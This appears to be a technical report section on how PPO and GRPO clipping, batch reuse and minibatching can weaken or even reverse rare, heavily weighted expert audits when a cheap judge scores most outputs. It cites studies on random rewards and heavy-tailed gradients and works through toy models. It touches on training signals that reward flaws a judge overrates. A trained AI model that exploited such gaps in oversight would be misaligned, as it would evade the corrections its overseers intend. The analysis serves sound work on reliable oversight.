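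Their models tolerated much of this noise. Late in training, an eight-billion-parameter Qwen3 model averaged 0.890 with correct tests, 0.884 with 20% of groups reversed, 0.870 with 30% and 0.806 with 40%. At 30%, the pull outside the band is 0.3|A|, three-quarters of the size of the mean advantage, yet the score was only two points lower than with correct tests. The pull is therefore compatible with effective learning when advantages are of ordinary size, although the experiment did not isolate its effect and the confidence intervals allow somewhat larger drops in score.

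Independent errors lowered the score more than errors that affected whole groups. When Plesner and colleagues reversed the results for 10% of responses one at a time, the best score was 0.864, compared with 0.891 when they reversed whole groups and 0.900 with correct tests. Audits are also independent from one response to the next. But the comparison is between two runs and six, and Plesner and colleagues attribute the difference to how GRPO normalises each group, which would affect training even without clipping.

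### An upper bound that grows as 1/q²

Theorists who study whether PPO converges also have to account for the bias. *An Approximate Ascent Approach To Prove Convergence of PPO* (2026) treats the later steps on a batch as biased substitutes for true policy-gradient steps, and lists clipping as one source of the bias. Su, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *A Closed-Loop Non-Asymptotic Convergence Analysis of PPO with Learned Critics and Clipping*, put a number on it. Their theorem limits the average squared length of the true gradient during training, which would fall to zero if training settled at a point where no small change improves the expected reward. Part of the limit does not shrink with more training, and clipping contributes this term to it:

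8G²A²κ(1 + 1/δ)²

- G is an upper limit on the length of ∇log π, the vector written s in the examples.
- A is the largest magnitude that any advantage reaches during training.
- κ is a cap on the average Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ, between the policy that generated the batch and the current one.
- δ is the half-width of the clipping band, written ε elsewhere in this account.

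A short argument leads to the same expression. Clipping can remove a sample's gradient only if |ρ − 1| is larger than δ, and that gradient has length at most ρAG. For such a sample, |ρ − 1|/δ is greater than 1, so ρ ≤ 1 + |ρ − 1| ≤ |ρ − 1|(1 + 1/δ). By Pinsker's inequality, the average of |ρ − 1| is at most √(2κ), so the average gradient that clipping removes has length at most GA√(2κ)(1 + 1/δ). Squaring this bound gives the term in the theorem, apart from a constant factor.

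If the largest advantage grows as 1/q, the term grows as 1/q². In the plain design with q = 0.01, the largest advantage rises from 1 to 100, so the term becomes ten thousand times larger. In the corrected design, an advantage of −199 makes it almost forty thousand times larger. These figures describe an upper limit on the bias, not the bias itself. Su and colleagues give the same warning about narrowing the band from 0.2 to 0.1 with κ fixed, which raises (1 + 1/δ)² from 36 to 121. They do not conclude that the actual bias rises.

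The bound is especially loose for rare, heavy weights because it is derived by assigning the largest advantage to every sample. If the ratio is unrelated to the sample's own audit, the average magnitude E|A| can replace the maximum. For the flawed summary, E|A| is 2.98, which makes the squared term about nine times larger than under a full audit. In the plain design, E|A| is 1 and the term does not grow. The factor of 1/q² can become relevant only once a heavy sample has moved its own ratio out of the band, because the largest advantages are then also the most likely to lose their gradients.

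The theorem also requires conditions that language-model training may not meet. It assumes that the cap on divergence holds at every step and that no relevant action has a probability close to zero. Su and colleagues state that the theorem does not cover neural-network PPO in general. In their small test, a simulated chain of eight decisions, clipping had no effect with 16 updates per batch but did with 64.

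### Random rewards as a test of clipping

To study how much clipping biases real training, researchers have trained language models on random rewards. If a coin flip decides each reward, E[A] is zero for every output, so the unclipped gradient averages to zero. The average clipped objective then reduces to −½E|A| · D(ρ), the pull towards the band. A model that consistently improves under such rewards might therefore be learning from clipping.

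In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a seven-billion-parameter mathematics model, with GRPO. Random rewards raised its accuracy on MATH-500, a set of competition-style problems, by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. Shao and colleagues attributed the gain from random rewards to clipping, which they argued amplifies behaviour that was already likely before training, such as this model's habit of reasoning in computer code. A token with a probability of 0.5 can gain 0.1 before it reaches the upper clipping limit, while a token with a probability of 0.01 can gain only 0.002.

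Other experiments confirm that the pull changes a model's behavior. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on random rewards with different settings of the two edges, averaging three runs per setting. Clipping at the lower edge increased the policy's entropy, which measures how evenly it spreads probability over possible tokens, and clipping at the upper edge decreased it. This follows from the average objective if most of the tokens outside the band are rare. Clipping at the upper edge then lowers the probability of rare tokens that have become more likely, which makes the output less varied, while clipping at the lower edge raises the probability of rare tokens that have become less likely.

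The probability ratio varies more for rare tokens. *What are Key Factors for Updates in RL for LLM Reasoning?* (2026) derives that the ratio's variance grows roughly as (1 − π)², where π is the token's probability when it was sampled, and a fit to training data gave an exponent of 1.90. As the trainer takes more steps per batch, clipping removes more of the rare tokens' gradients, and common tokens come to dominate the update.

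It is much more doubtful that clipping also explains the improvement in mathematics. In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) trained the same Qwen model on random rewards several times with clipping and several times without. The runs without clipping often improved, and some of those with clipping got worse. Clipping was active for about 0.1% of tokens on average and never for more than 0.2%. It did influence the policy, since entropy fell with clipping and rose without it, but the model did not need clipping to improve.

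Chen and colleagues also calculated that, in a simplified model of the update with their own training settings, the unclipped term was at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping at the upper edge. They conclude that the correction is too small to teach the model anything. This is weaker evidence than their runs without clipping, because the calculation compares average magnitudes. Under random rewards, the unclipped terms are as often positive as negative and largely cancel over many samples, while a bias adds up. If a correction one-seventeenth as large always had the same sign, its sum would exceed the typical sum of the random terms after about 300 independent samples (17² = 289).

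*Probe with Participation Trophies* provides more direct evidence. It took versions of OLMo-2, an open seven-billion-parameter model, saved during its original training and trained each for 500 steps on arithmetic problems with random rewards. One version started at 13.5% accuracy and gained 26.8 points on average, because four of its eight runs ended between 59% and 77.5%. Across twelve versions from the last stage of the original training, the average change ranged from −11.8 to +26.8 points. In the newer experiments, at least one token was outside the clipping band in 1,057 of 434,000 gradient steps, or about 0.24%. In an earlier set of 55 runs, no token was outside the band in any of the 27,500 steps, and some models still improved, so clipping cannot have caused those gains.

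One rival explanation is that the model had already seen the test. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of this debate, reports that when given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed 54.6% of them correctly from memory, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2026) generated new arithmetic problems that no model could have memorised and found steady gains only with accurate rewards. But memorisation cannot be the full explanation, since the OLMo-2 experiments also used newly generated problems. Chen and colleagues found similar gains in a distilled Llama model, and suggest that strong models benefit because they produce fewer wrong answers for a random reward to reinforce.

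Oertell, Zhan and colleagues (2025) found that accuracy under random rewards stayed flat with two simpler algorithms, RLOO and REBEL, but could rise or fall considerably with PPO and GRPO. On a toy problem unrelated to language, GRPO drifted towards choices that were likely at the start, while the basic policy gradient did not. This fits the account of Shao and colleagues, although these algorithms differ in more than clipping. *Checking the Checkers* describes the question as open because the studies used different prompts, models and clipping settings. The evidence suggests that clipping does affect entropy, but that gains in accuracy do not depend on clipping.

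### An average gradient of zero can still change behaviour

Models can drift even without clipping because the average gradient does not determine the average behaviour. Suppose a policy gives an answer a probability of 0.8, and a random step moves the answer's log-odds up or down by 1 with equal chance. The probability becomes either 0.916 or 0.595, so it falls to 0.756 on average even though the average step is zero. *Probe with Participation Trophies* gives the general rule that, for small steps, the average change in a smooth quantity depends on its curvature, the variance of the gradient and the square of the step size.

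Rare audits add 396 to the variance of the flawed summary's reward, so its advantage has an average square of 397, compared with 1 under a full audit. At the same step size, the part of the drift that comes from the flawed summary's own random push is therefore 397 times as large, even on the first gradient step, when the average gradient is exactly right. Smaller steps reduce this drift faster than they slow learning, because the drift shrinks with the square of the step size.

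### Why random rewards understate the risk for audits

The random-reward experiments cover only small advantages. Chen and colleagues used 16 responses per prompt, which limits advantages to a magnitude of at most 3.75. An unnormalised advantage of −199 is more than 50 times as large, so a step size that keeps 99.9% of tokens inside the band in a random-reward run could push many tokens of an audited response outside it.

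The overall clipping rate can also be low when many audited tokens are clipped. With q = 0.01, audited responses contain about 1% of a batch's tokens. If all the clipped tokens were in those responses, an overall clipping rate of 0.1% would mean that a tenth of the audited tokens had lost their gradients. Training software commonly reports only the overall rate, which would be the same if the clipped tokens were spread evenly over the batch.

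## What happens when the same batch is used for several passes?

From the second pass over a batch, an audited output's ratio depends partly on its own reward, so finding where the policy ends up requires following it step by step. In *Beyond the Boundaries of Proximal Policy Optimization*, Tan, Toledo and colleagues (2024) treat a whole iteration as the estimate of a single update, equal to the parameters after the last gradient step minus those before the first. By that measure, an audit's influence is its share of the total movement over all the steps, including the first, where it has its full weight.

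Two toy models illustrate the movement. Both use plain gradient ascent on the sum of the samples' clipped terms, so the step size applies to each sample separately. The clipping band runs from 0.8 to 1.2.

### One audit against a hundred labels

Suppose a policy chooses between two equally likely answers in each of 100 contexts, such as unrelated questions, and a change in one context has no effect on the others. The trainer samples one answer per context, and all 100 happen to be good. With full labels, every context has A = 1. In the plain design with q = 0.01 and a baseline of zero, a typical batch has one context with A = 100 and 99 with A = 0.

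Let p be the probability of the sampled answer and d its log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p). At the start p = 0.5 and d = 0, so the ratio is ρ = 2p. The policy computes p from two scores, as in the earlier two-answer example, and a gradient step moves the scores in opposite directions by ηρA(1 − p). The update rule is therefore

d ← d + 2η · ρ · A · (1 − p) = d + 4ηA · p(1 − p), as long as ρ ≤ 1.2

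d stays where it is once ρ > 1.2

With η = 0.001, the first step moves d by 0.001 in each fully labelled context and by 0.1 in the audited one. The total movement over all contexts is the same for both. The table shows how this total changes over 40 steps, each using the whole batch.

| Steps | Full labels | One audit, no clipping | One audit, clipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
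| 4 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.49 |
| 40 | 4.00 | 2.44 | 0.49 |

After four steps, the audited answer has a ratio of 1.196, just inside the clipping band. The fifth step raises it to 1.24, outside the band, and the remaining 35 steps don't raise it further.

Clipping causes only part of the gap between 4.00 and 0.49. The rest comes from saturation, because a probability close to 1 has little room to rise. Without clipping, the audited answer's probability would reach 0.92, and p(1 − p), which scales every step, would fall from 0.25 to 0.07. The fully labelled contexts avoid this because each moves only from 0.50 to 0.51. Saturation accounts for 1.56 of the gap and clipping for 1.95. After ten steps, the losses are 0.06 from saturation and 0.45 from clipping. Comparing only full labels with clipped audits would overstate the loss from clipping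 after 40 steps by about 80%.

Reusing the audited sample increases the movement from 0.10 after a single step to 0.49. Reaching 4.0 with single steps would take 40 audits in 40 different contexts. Reuse is worthwhile when expert time is the main expense, but only until clipping stops the sample from contributing to the update.

As each step changes the ratio of an isolated sample by about η · |A| · ‖s‖², a sample keeps its full weight over K passes if

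K · η · |A| · ‖s‖² < ε, approximately

In the example, ‖s‖² is 0.5, so the ratio moves by about 0.05 per pass and covers the distance of 0.2 in four passes. A trainer who doubles the number of passes can keep the audit active by halving the step size, but then the total movement of the unaudited samples also stays the same. The next table shows how the outcome after 40 passes depends on the step size.

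| Step size | Full labels | One audit, clipping | Passes until clipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.40 | 0.395 | 42 |
| 0.001 | 4.00 | 0.49 | 5 |
| 0.01 | 39.5 | 1.00 | 1 |

At the smallest step size, clipping never takes effect within the 40 passes, and the audit gives almost the same result as the full labels. At the largest step size, the audit produces a larger change than it does at smaller step sizes, because its only step overshoots the clipping boundary, but this is still one-fortieth of the change from the full labels.

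In this example, the shortfall slows learning without changing its direction, because every reward that moves the policy has the same weight and nothing pushes the policy the other way. The shortfall is more harmful in the corrected design, where unaudited outputs also have rewards.

### How repeated passes can reverse a penalty

Take again the 100 flawed summaries, of which one has A = −199 after an audit and the other 99 have A = +1. If the summaries had identical gradients, a single ratio would describe them all. Real summaries also differ in wording, so the second toy model splits the logarithm of each ratio into a shared part h and a private part uᵢ:

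log ρᵢ = h + uᵢ

The shared part is the model's tendency to produce the flaw, which carries over to summaries it has not yet written. The private part concerns only the exact text of summary i. Both start at zero, and every step changes them by

h ← h + η · Σ Mᵢ ρᵢ Aᵢ

uᵢ ← uᵢ + η · Mᵢ ρᵢ Aᵢ

where Mᵢ is 0 if clipping has removed the gradient of summary i and 1 otherwise. On the first step every ratio is 1, so with η = 0.001 the shared part changes by 0.001 × (99 − 199) = −0.10. A full audit would give the same. The table shows the next nine steps on the same batch.

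| Step | Audited summary's ratio before the step | Is the penalty active? | h after the step | h without clipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | yes | −0.10 | −0.10 |
| 2 | 0.74 | no | −0.01 | −0.16 |
| 3 | 0.81 | yes | −0.07 | −0.19 |
| 4 | 0.65 | no | +0.02 | −0.21 |
| 5 | 0.71 | no | +0.12 | −0.23 |
| 6 | 0.79 | no | +0.23 | −0.23 |
| 7 | 0.88 | yes | +0.06 | −0.22 |
| 8 | 0.62 | no | +0.16 | −0.21 |
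| 9 | 0.69 | no | +0.28 | −0.20 |
| 10 | 0.77 | no | +0.28 | −0.18 |

The audited summary's penalty lowers both parts of its ratio. After the first step the private part is −0.20, almost enough by itself to put the summary below the band. Clipping then removes the penalty, while the other 99 summaries remain inside the band and raise h again. The audited summary's ratio rises with h until the penalty becomes active again. Each active step lowers the private part further, to −0.36 after the third step and −0.54 after the seventh, so h has to rise further each time before the penalty returns. After the ninth step the other 99 summaries have passed the band's upper edge at 1.2, so all 100 gradients are zero and further passes change nothing.

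A new summary with the flaw shares h but has no private part yet, so at h = +0.28 the flaw is about 32% more likely than before the iteration. The experts' finding, correctly weighted, should have made it less likely. If training had stopped after one step, the flaw would have been 10% less likely. With a full audit and the same clipping, h would have reached −0.27 after three steps and stayed there. Taking one step on each of ten fresh batches with the same composition would have brought h to −1.0, but would have required ten audits instead of one.

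h also ends up positive when the batch contains zero or two audits. With no audits, all 100 summaries push h upwards, and it stops at +0.21. With two, it is at +0.16 after ten steps. Batches with zero, one or two audits make up 92% of all batches, and the remaining 8% are too few to make the average negative.

The reversal depends on the private part, and a short calculation for very small steps shows by how much. Suppose the private part learns at w times the speed of the shared part (w = 1 in the table). Once the audited summary reaches the edge at 0.8, its penalty switches on and off and keeps the ratio there. Let r be the rate at which the other summaries push h up, and x the average rate at which the penalty pushes it down. The penalty also lowers the private part at the rate wx. For the ratio to stay at the edge, these changes must cancel:

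r − x − wx = 0, so x = r/(1 + w)

and h rises at the rate r − x = r · w/(1 + w)

With w = 1, the shared part rises at half the speed it would have without any audit, and with w = 0.1 it rises at 9% of that speed. With w = 0, all the summaries share one ratio, and no reversal is possible because the penalty becomes active again as soon as the non-audit rewards bring that ratio back above 0.8. In the toy model, h is then −0.22 after ten steps, close to −0.223, the logarithm of 0.8. The reversal is also impossible if the trainer takes a single step per batch, since clipping then never applies.

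Smaller steps delay the reversal but don't prevent it. At η = 0.0001, the penalty stays active for nine passes, and h is still −0.07 after the tenth pass and first becomes positive after the 24th. Swapping all the signs, so that one audited bonus opposes 99 unaudited penalties, leads to a similar reversal.

The model is much simpler than a real language model. It has no limit on total probability, and its penalty switches on and off for a whole summary at once, whereas tokens in a real response leave the band at different times. It also assumes that the 99 unaudited summaries share only the flaw, so no other audit or correctly scored summary opposes them. It still shows that four ordinary conditions are enough to produce the reversal: a heavy penalty, lighter rewards with the opposite sign, partly shared gradients and repeated passes.

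### Reuse has a cost even without clipping

The last column of the table also reverses direction. Without clipping, h falls for six steps, then rises, and would become positive after the sixteenth. This happens because each gradient contains the factor ρ. By the tenth step the audited summary's ratio has fallen to 0.32, so its penalty has less than a third of its original strength, while the ratios of the other 99 are still about 0.82. The lower weight is right for that exact text, which the policy now produces less often, but it is too low for other texts with the flaw. Their probability has not fallen as much, and the batch contains no other audited example of them.

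The theorem by Su and colleagues accounts for this loss separately from clipping. Besides the clipping term, their limit on the squared gradient contains a term for the repeated use of a finite batch,

16R²G²A² · min(1, S/(4B))

where R is an upper limit on the ratio, S the number of different outputs that the policy could produce and B the number it sampled. G and A are again the upper limits on the length of ∇log π and on the advantage. The term arises because later steps depend on parameters that have already adapted to the same samples. For a language model S is astronomically large, so the minimum equals 1 and, under this bound, a larger batch does not help. Like the clipping term, it grows as 1/q² and is only an upper limit.

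Removing clipping is also risky because, in the toy model, nothing then stops h from growing once it is positive. The ratios of the 99 unaudited summaries grow with h and strengthen their own gradients. Clipping stops this growth near the upper edge of the band, but less reliably in real networks, where samples share parameters in more complicated ways. In tests on Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, *You May Not Need Ratio Clipping in PPO* (2022) found ratios between about 0.007 and 4.5 with a band of only 0.9 to 1.1, and the ratios kept growing as the number of epochs increased. Wang and colleagues explain this with a condition for when gradients push a clipped sample further outside the band.

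### What minibatches change

The toy models take every step on the full batch. If the trainer splits the 100 summaries into four minibatches of 25 and makes one pass, each summary is used in only one step. If the audited summary is in the first minibatch, the first step lowers h by 0.175 and the next three raise it to −0.11. If it is in the last minibatch, the other summaries first raise h to +0.08. The penalty then acts on a ratio of 1.08, slightly more strongly than at the start, and the pass again ends at −0.11. Clipping has no effect in either case. The risk of clipping arises in the second pass, when the audited summary returns with a ratio that its own penalty has lowered.

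Even in a single pass, clipping can discard an audit if two audited summaries share a flaw. After the first lowers h by 0.175, the second starts with a ratio of 0.84, which is still inside the clipping band. At twice the step size, it would start at 0.70, and clipping would remove its penalty before the trainer had used it, so the expert's 15-minute audit would have no effect on the policy. Shuffling decides which of the two audits is lost, so neither is systematically disadvantaged, but the batch still underweights the flaw.

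When the objective is an average over samples, minibatch size also changes how much each sample affects a step. If the trainer splits a batch of 100 into minibatches of 25 and leaves the learning rate unchanged, each sample's effect on its step becomes four times as large. In the toy model, the minibatch that contains the audited sample then lowers h by 0.70 in a single step. A trainer who compares minibatch sizes therefore has to adjust the learning rate before attributing differences to the number of updates.

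### Heavy-tailed gradients in simulated robots

Researchers studied the combination of large advantages and repeated passes before language models became the main use of PPO. In *On Proximal Policy Optimization's Heavy-tailed Gradients*, Garg, Zhanson and colleagues (2021) asked whether PPO's clipping rules work mainly by protecting training from outliers. A distribution has heavy tails if extreme values are much more common than under a normal distribution. Their main measure of heavy tails was kurtosis, which depends on the fourth power of each value's distance from the mean, so a few large gradients can raise it sharply.

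The experiments trained agents on eight tasks in MuJoCo, a physics simulator, with 30 random seeds for each. Each iteration collected 2,048 samples, split them into 32 minibatches of 64 and made ten passes, for 320 gradient steps in total. Every ratio is 1 on the first of these steps, which cleanly separates it from the other 319.

On the first step, the gradients became more heavy-tailed as training progressed, and the advantages alone caused this. When Garg and colleagues divided each gradient by its advantage, the heavy tails disappeared. Nearly all the outliers were negative advantages, while the distribution of positive ones hardly changed. They attribute this to the learned baseline, which overestimated the value of actions that turned out badly.

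On later steps the ratios added to the problem. To observe them without interference, Garg and colleagues used a version of PPO with no clipping of any kind. The advantages stay fixed during an iteration, so their tails did not change, but those of the ratios grew with every pass, especially early in training. A simple case explains how quickly this can happen. Simulated robots usually draw their actions from a normal distribution. If its standard deviation grows from σ₀ to σ, the ratio has a tail index of

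σ² / (σ² − σ₀²)

and only moments of an order below this index are finite. An increase of 10% gives an index of 5.8, which is harmless for most purposes. An increase of 50% gives 1.8, and the variance of the ratio is then infinite.

Garg and colleagues then trained the unclipped version with 10, 20 and 30 epochs per batch. Performance fell as the number of epochs rose, and training became unstable at 30. The average divergence between successive policies stayed small throughout, which supports their view that a few extreme ratios, rather than a large overall change in the policy, caused the decline and instability. When they recomputed the gradients with PPO's clipping rules, most of the additional heavy-tailedness disappeared.

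Clipping limits how much repeated passes can add to a heavy sample's influence, but it doesn't reduce the advantages, so each active push keeps its full strength. In the first toy model, clipping held the audited answer to 0.49 over 40 passes, but the initial push was 0.10, a hundred times that of a labelled answer. With a step size of 0.01, the first push alone was 1.00.

To test whether the outlying advantages were harmful, Garg and colleagues capped the negative ones at a threshold chosen separately for each task. Results improved on five of the eight tasks and did not change on the other three. They present the capping as a diagnostic rather than a practical method, because tuning a threshold for every task takes a lot of computation.

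They proposed replacing three of PPO's safeguards (ratio clipping, gradient-norm clipping and clipping of the baseline's training objective) with a robust average. The trainer divides each minibatch into eight blocks, averages the gradients within each block and takes the geometric median of the eight averages, which is the point with the smallest total distance to all of them. A single block with an extreme average has little influence on this point. On seven of the eight tasks, the method clearly improved on unclipped PPO and came close to standard PPO without surpassing it.

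These remedies would be harmful with audits. In the experiments, the extreme advantages came largely from errors in the learned baseline, and training lost little when the trainer suppressed them. An advantage of −199 is extreme by design and contains the expert's verdict on a hundred summaries. A geometric median would discard most such verdicts. With q = 0.01, a block of eight outputs has a 7.7% chance of containing an audit, so on average only 0.6 of the eight blocks would contain one, and the median would follow the others. The experiments make a good case for suppressing outliers in ordinary reinforcement learning, but not when the outliers are deliberate.

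### How many updates language-model training takes

Language models are now trained with far fewer steps per batch than the 320 that were normal for simulated robots. Some recent work takes only one, in which case clipping never takes effect. In *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament*, Gao, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained a nine-billion-parameter model with one update per batch. *When Do Larger Batches Help Scale LLM Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) does the same in its standard set-up for PPO and GRPO.

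Other trainers use a few updates per batch. *How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?* (Tian, Xie and Wei, 2026) describes four as typical. This is the batch size divided by the minibatch size, so each response is used in one update. The policy changes four times, but the trainer makes only one pass over the batch, so the reversal in the second toy model does not occur. Only updates on other responses can move an audited response out of the band before its turn.

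*Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs* (Zheng, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compared one, two, four and eight updates per batch, again with a single pass. The model was a 30-billion-parameter mixture of experts, in which each token activates only some parts of the network. Every update used 1,024 responses, so a batch for eight updates contained 8,192. Training was most stable with one update. With two or four, it collapsed early unless the trainer used clipping and kept each token's choice of experts fixed during the updates. Once training was stable, the different settings reached similar peak scores. Even with two updates per batch, therefore, a trainer who wants to protect audited responses cannot simply switch clipping off.

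Updates on other responses can push a token's ratio outside the clipping band before its own response is used. Tian and colleagues generated enough text for 1,024 updates at a time and made one pass over it. With the usual band of 0.8 to 1.2, a growing share of tokens fell outside it. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the average score across five mathematics benchmarks was 41.8%, compared with 47.3% at four updates per batch. When they widened the band to run from 0 to 5, the model learned quickly at first and then collapsed.

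Tian and colleagues traced the collapse to responses with negative advantages. In the runs that failed, the average ratio of tokens in these responses dropped sharply, so training had suppressed them far beyond the usual limit. The tokens whose ratios fell below 0.0001 were not the main cause, because masking them did not prevent the collapse, whereas masking the tokens that came after them did. Those later tokens still had ordinary ratios and kept receiving updates, even though the policy would hardly ever produce the text before them. The weight on an audited penalty would multiply updates of this kind. Their experiments used rewards of ordinary size, so such a penalty may become dangerous well before 1,024 updates.

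Old samples can still be useful. In another experiment, Tian and colleagues trained on one fixed set of responses, using their own method with the wider band and a rule that drops badly drifted negative responses. Training with small minibatches (1,259 updates) led to an average score of 44.2%, compared with 41.9% for large ones (157 updates), so the benefit of the extra updates outweighed the harm from staler samples.

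*What are Key Factors for Updates in RL for LLM Reasoning?* compares 2 and 16 updates per batch, the numbers used by two earlier groups that had reached opposite conclusions about which tokens to train on. The clipped update was similar in length to the one a single step on the same data would have given, but its direction differed by about 47 degrees, averaged over the main directions of each layer's gradient. Some of that angle must come from the policy moving between updates rather than from clipping, since the comparison changes both at once. Going from 2 to 16 updates had mixed effects on results with DAPO, a variant of GRPO with a higher upper clipping limit. The average mathematics score of a seven-billion-parameter model fell from 38.7% to 36.0%, while a smaller model's score on number puzzles rose from 73.3% to 74.4%.

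True repeated passes, which both toy models assume, are less common but still occur. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (2026) compared one and three epochs per batch. With external rewards, GRPO did best with three epochs, peaking at 17.8% on a set of programming problems. When the reward was the model's own confidence, measured as low entropy, three epochs made training collapse faster. More passes thus strengthened whatever behaviour was rewarded, wanted or not. A cheap judge that gives high scores to a flaw is a similarly unreliable source of reward, and in the corrected design it acts on 99% of the batch.

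*Target Policy Optimization* (2026) used four epochs for PPO, GRPO and its own method, all of which restrain the policy in some way. It also tested four epochs with DG, a policy-gradient method with no ratios and no such restraint, and DG did worse than with one epoch in seven of eight settings. When a small network had to copy a sequence in reverse, DG's final error was 48.3% with four epochs and 2.0% with one.

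The most reassuring result for repeated passes comes from simulations by Gao and colleagues, in which clipped training with up to eight epochs per batch ended close to the policies that their theory predicts without clipping. The summed difference in probabilities was at most 0.074, whereas the predictions for the two algorithms they compared were 0.50 to 1.10 apart. They explain that at a policy where the average update is zero, the ratios stay at 1 and clipping has no effect. This argument is weaker when audits are rare. Even if the average update is zero, a batch without an audit moves the policy one way and a batch with an audit moves it much further the other way. The ratios then move away from 1 in nearly every batch, and clipping reduces the two movements by different amounts.

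## Do rare large penalties and rare large bonuses fare differently?

On the first gradient step on a fresh batch, advantages of −199 and +199 push an output's probability equally hard in opposite directions. On later steps, clipping stops an audited bonus sooner than an audited penalty, and it is tightest on outputs that were unlikely to begin with. Penalties also weaken apart from clipping, because as they make an output less likely, it comes up in audits less often.

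### Room to move

Clipping limits the ratio of an output's new probability to the probability at which the trainer sampled it, so the change it permits is proportional to the sampling probability. The table shows where clipping removes the gradient, though a large step can overshoot these points.

| Probability when sampled | Bonus stops at (edge 1.2) | Bonus stops at (edge 1.28) | Penalty stops at (edge 0.8) |
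|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.0012 | 0.00128 | 0.0008 |
| 0.01 | 0.012 | 0.0128 | 0.008 |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.64 | 0.4 |
| 0.9 | never | never | 0.72 |

A single wider band would not suit every output. *BandPO* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a token with a probability of 0.08, which can gain only 0.016 under the usual band. To let it gain 0.4, the trainer would have to raise the band's upper edge from 1.2 to about 6. The same edge would allow a token at 0.8 to gain 4.0, although its probability can rise by only 0.2 before it reaches 1.

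Suppose a model gives a flawed answer 90% of the time and the correct one 10% of the time. Within one batch, a penalty on the flawed answer can lower its probability to 72%, which raises the correct answer's to 28%. A bonus on the correct answer can raise its probability only to 12%. The penalty can therefore shift the probabilities nine times as much as the bonus before clipping stops it, even though both audits concern the same choice.

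Over many batches the difference is smaller. If the policy stops exactly at the edge of the 0.8 to 1.2 band each time, an output needs 35 batches to rise from a probability of 0.001 to 0.5, because 1.2 to the power of 35 is the first power of 1.2 above 500. Falling back to 0.001 takes 28 batches, because a drop to 0.8 is a larger proportional change than a rise to 1.2. With an upper edge of 1.25, the rise would also take 28 batches.

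### DAPO's higher upper edge

The best-known attempt to let bonuses raise a token's probability further before clipping is *DAPO* (2025), a reinforcement-learning system that ByteDance and Tsinghua University released for training reasoning models. In early runs with ordinary clipping, the policy's entropy collapsed, and the model gave nearly identical responses to some prompts. Tokens clipped at the upper limit had an average probability below 0.2, so the limit was mostly holding back unlikely tokens. DAPO's remedy, Clip-Higher, keeps the lower limit on the probability ratio at 0.8 and raises the upper limit to 1.28.

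Entropy was higher with the change. When the developers added it to a 32-billion-parameter model's training, the score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose from 36 to 38. It was one of five techniques added cumulatively, which together raised the score from 30 to 50, so the two-point gain depends on what the developers had already changed. They took 16 gradient steps per batch, which gave clipping many opportunities to take effect.

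With the edge at 1.28, the climb from 0.001 to 0.5 takes 26 batches, slightly fewer than the 28 the descent takes. An audited bonus of 100 can now add 28 to the objective before it is clipped, instead of 20. But an output with probability 0.01 still gains only 0.0028 per batch. The higher edge may also have a drawback. *BandPO* cites another group's finding that it delays entropy collapse but often leads to a collapse in performance later.

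Raising the upper edge does not help an audited penalty that has reached the lower edge. *DAPO* leaves the lower edge unchanged because widening it would let training push unlikely tokens to a probability near zero, after which the policy would no longer sample them. *NGRPO* (2025), another variant of GRPO, tightens the lower edge. Its advantages sum to less than zero in every group, and to keep this from destabilising training, it stops penalties at a ratio of 0.84 and bonuses at 1.24. These precautions are sensible when thousands of ordinary penalties act on each batch, but a tighter lower edge also removes a penalty sooner when it is the only one in the batch and comes from an expert's verdict that stands for a hundred outputs.

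### How often an audit finds the output

A reward affects training only if the policy produces the output and the trainer selects it for an audit. For an output with a probability of 0.001 and an audit probability of 0.01, this happens on average once in 100,000 draws. If the output's probability is 0.5, it happens once in 200. Bonuses therefore become more frequent as they raise the output's probability, while a penalty that lowers it makes further penalties rarer.

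Suppose that each audit of an output moves its probability exactly to the edge of the clipping band, that no batch contains two such audits, and that nothing else changes the probability. The expected number of draws until the next audit is 1/(0.01 · p), where p is the current probability, and adding these waits gives the expected total. Raising the probability from 0.001 to 0.5 takes about 600,000 draws, slightly more than half of them before it has doubled. Lowering it from 0.5 to 0.001 takes about 410,000 draws. The first 44,000 bring it below 0.01, and the other 90% are spent reducing it from there to 0.001. Audits can therefore make a common flaw uncommon in relatively few draws, but eliminating it takes many more.

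Clipping makes the problem worse because it ends each penalty early. *Klear-Reasoner* (2025) describes this as delayed convergence on negative samples, meaning that the model must repeatedly produce similar poor responses before training corrects them. If every response has a reliable score, the next poor response continues the correction. With q = 0.01, the model produces the flaw a hundred times on average before it is audited again.

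In the corrected design, the judge's reward also acts between audits. A good summary that the judge underrates gets a reward of −1 each time it goes unaudited, which happens on average 99 times before its first audit and the bonus of +199. If each of these penalties lowers the logarithm of the summary's probability by 0.001, the summary becomes about 9% less likely before that audit; if each lowers it by 0.01, the summary becomes 63% less likely. As the summary becomes less likely, the audit that would reverse the decline is also delayed. A flawed summary that the judge overrates becomes more common through its undeserved rewards, so its audit comes sooner. This difference arises even if the trainer takes one step per batch and clipping never acts.

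### Reuse strengthens bonuses and weakens penalties

When the trainer reuses a batch, each sample's gradient contains the factor ρ. A bonus raises its own ratio and so becomes stronger with every pass, while a penalty lowers its ratio and becomes weaker. For an isolated sample, let a be η · |A| · ‖s‖², the amount by which the first pass changes the logarithm of its ratio. If the steps are small and the output stays unlikely enough for ‖s‖² to remain constant, log ρ changes by about aρ on every pass. Without clipping, the ratio after K passes is then

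bonus: ρ = 1/(1 − aK)

penalty: ρ = 1/(1 + aK)

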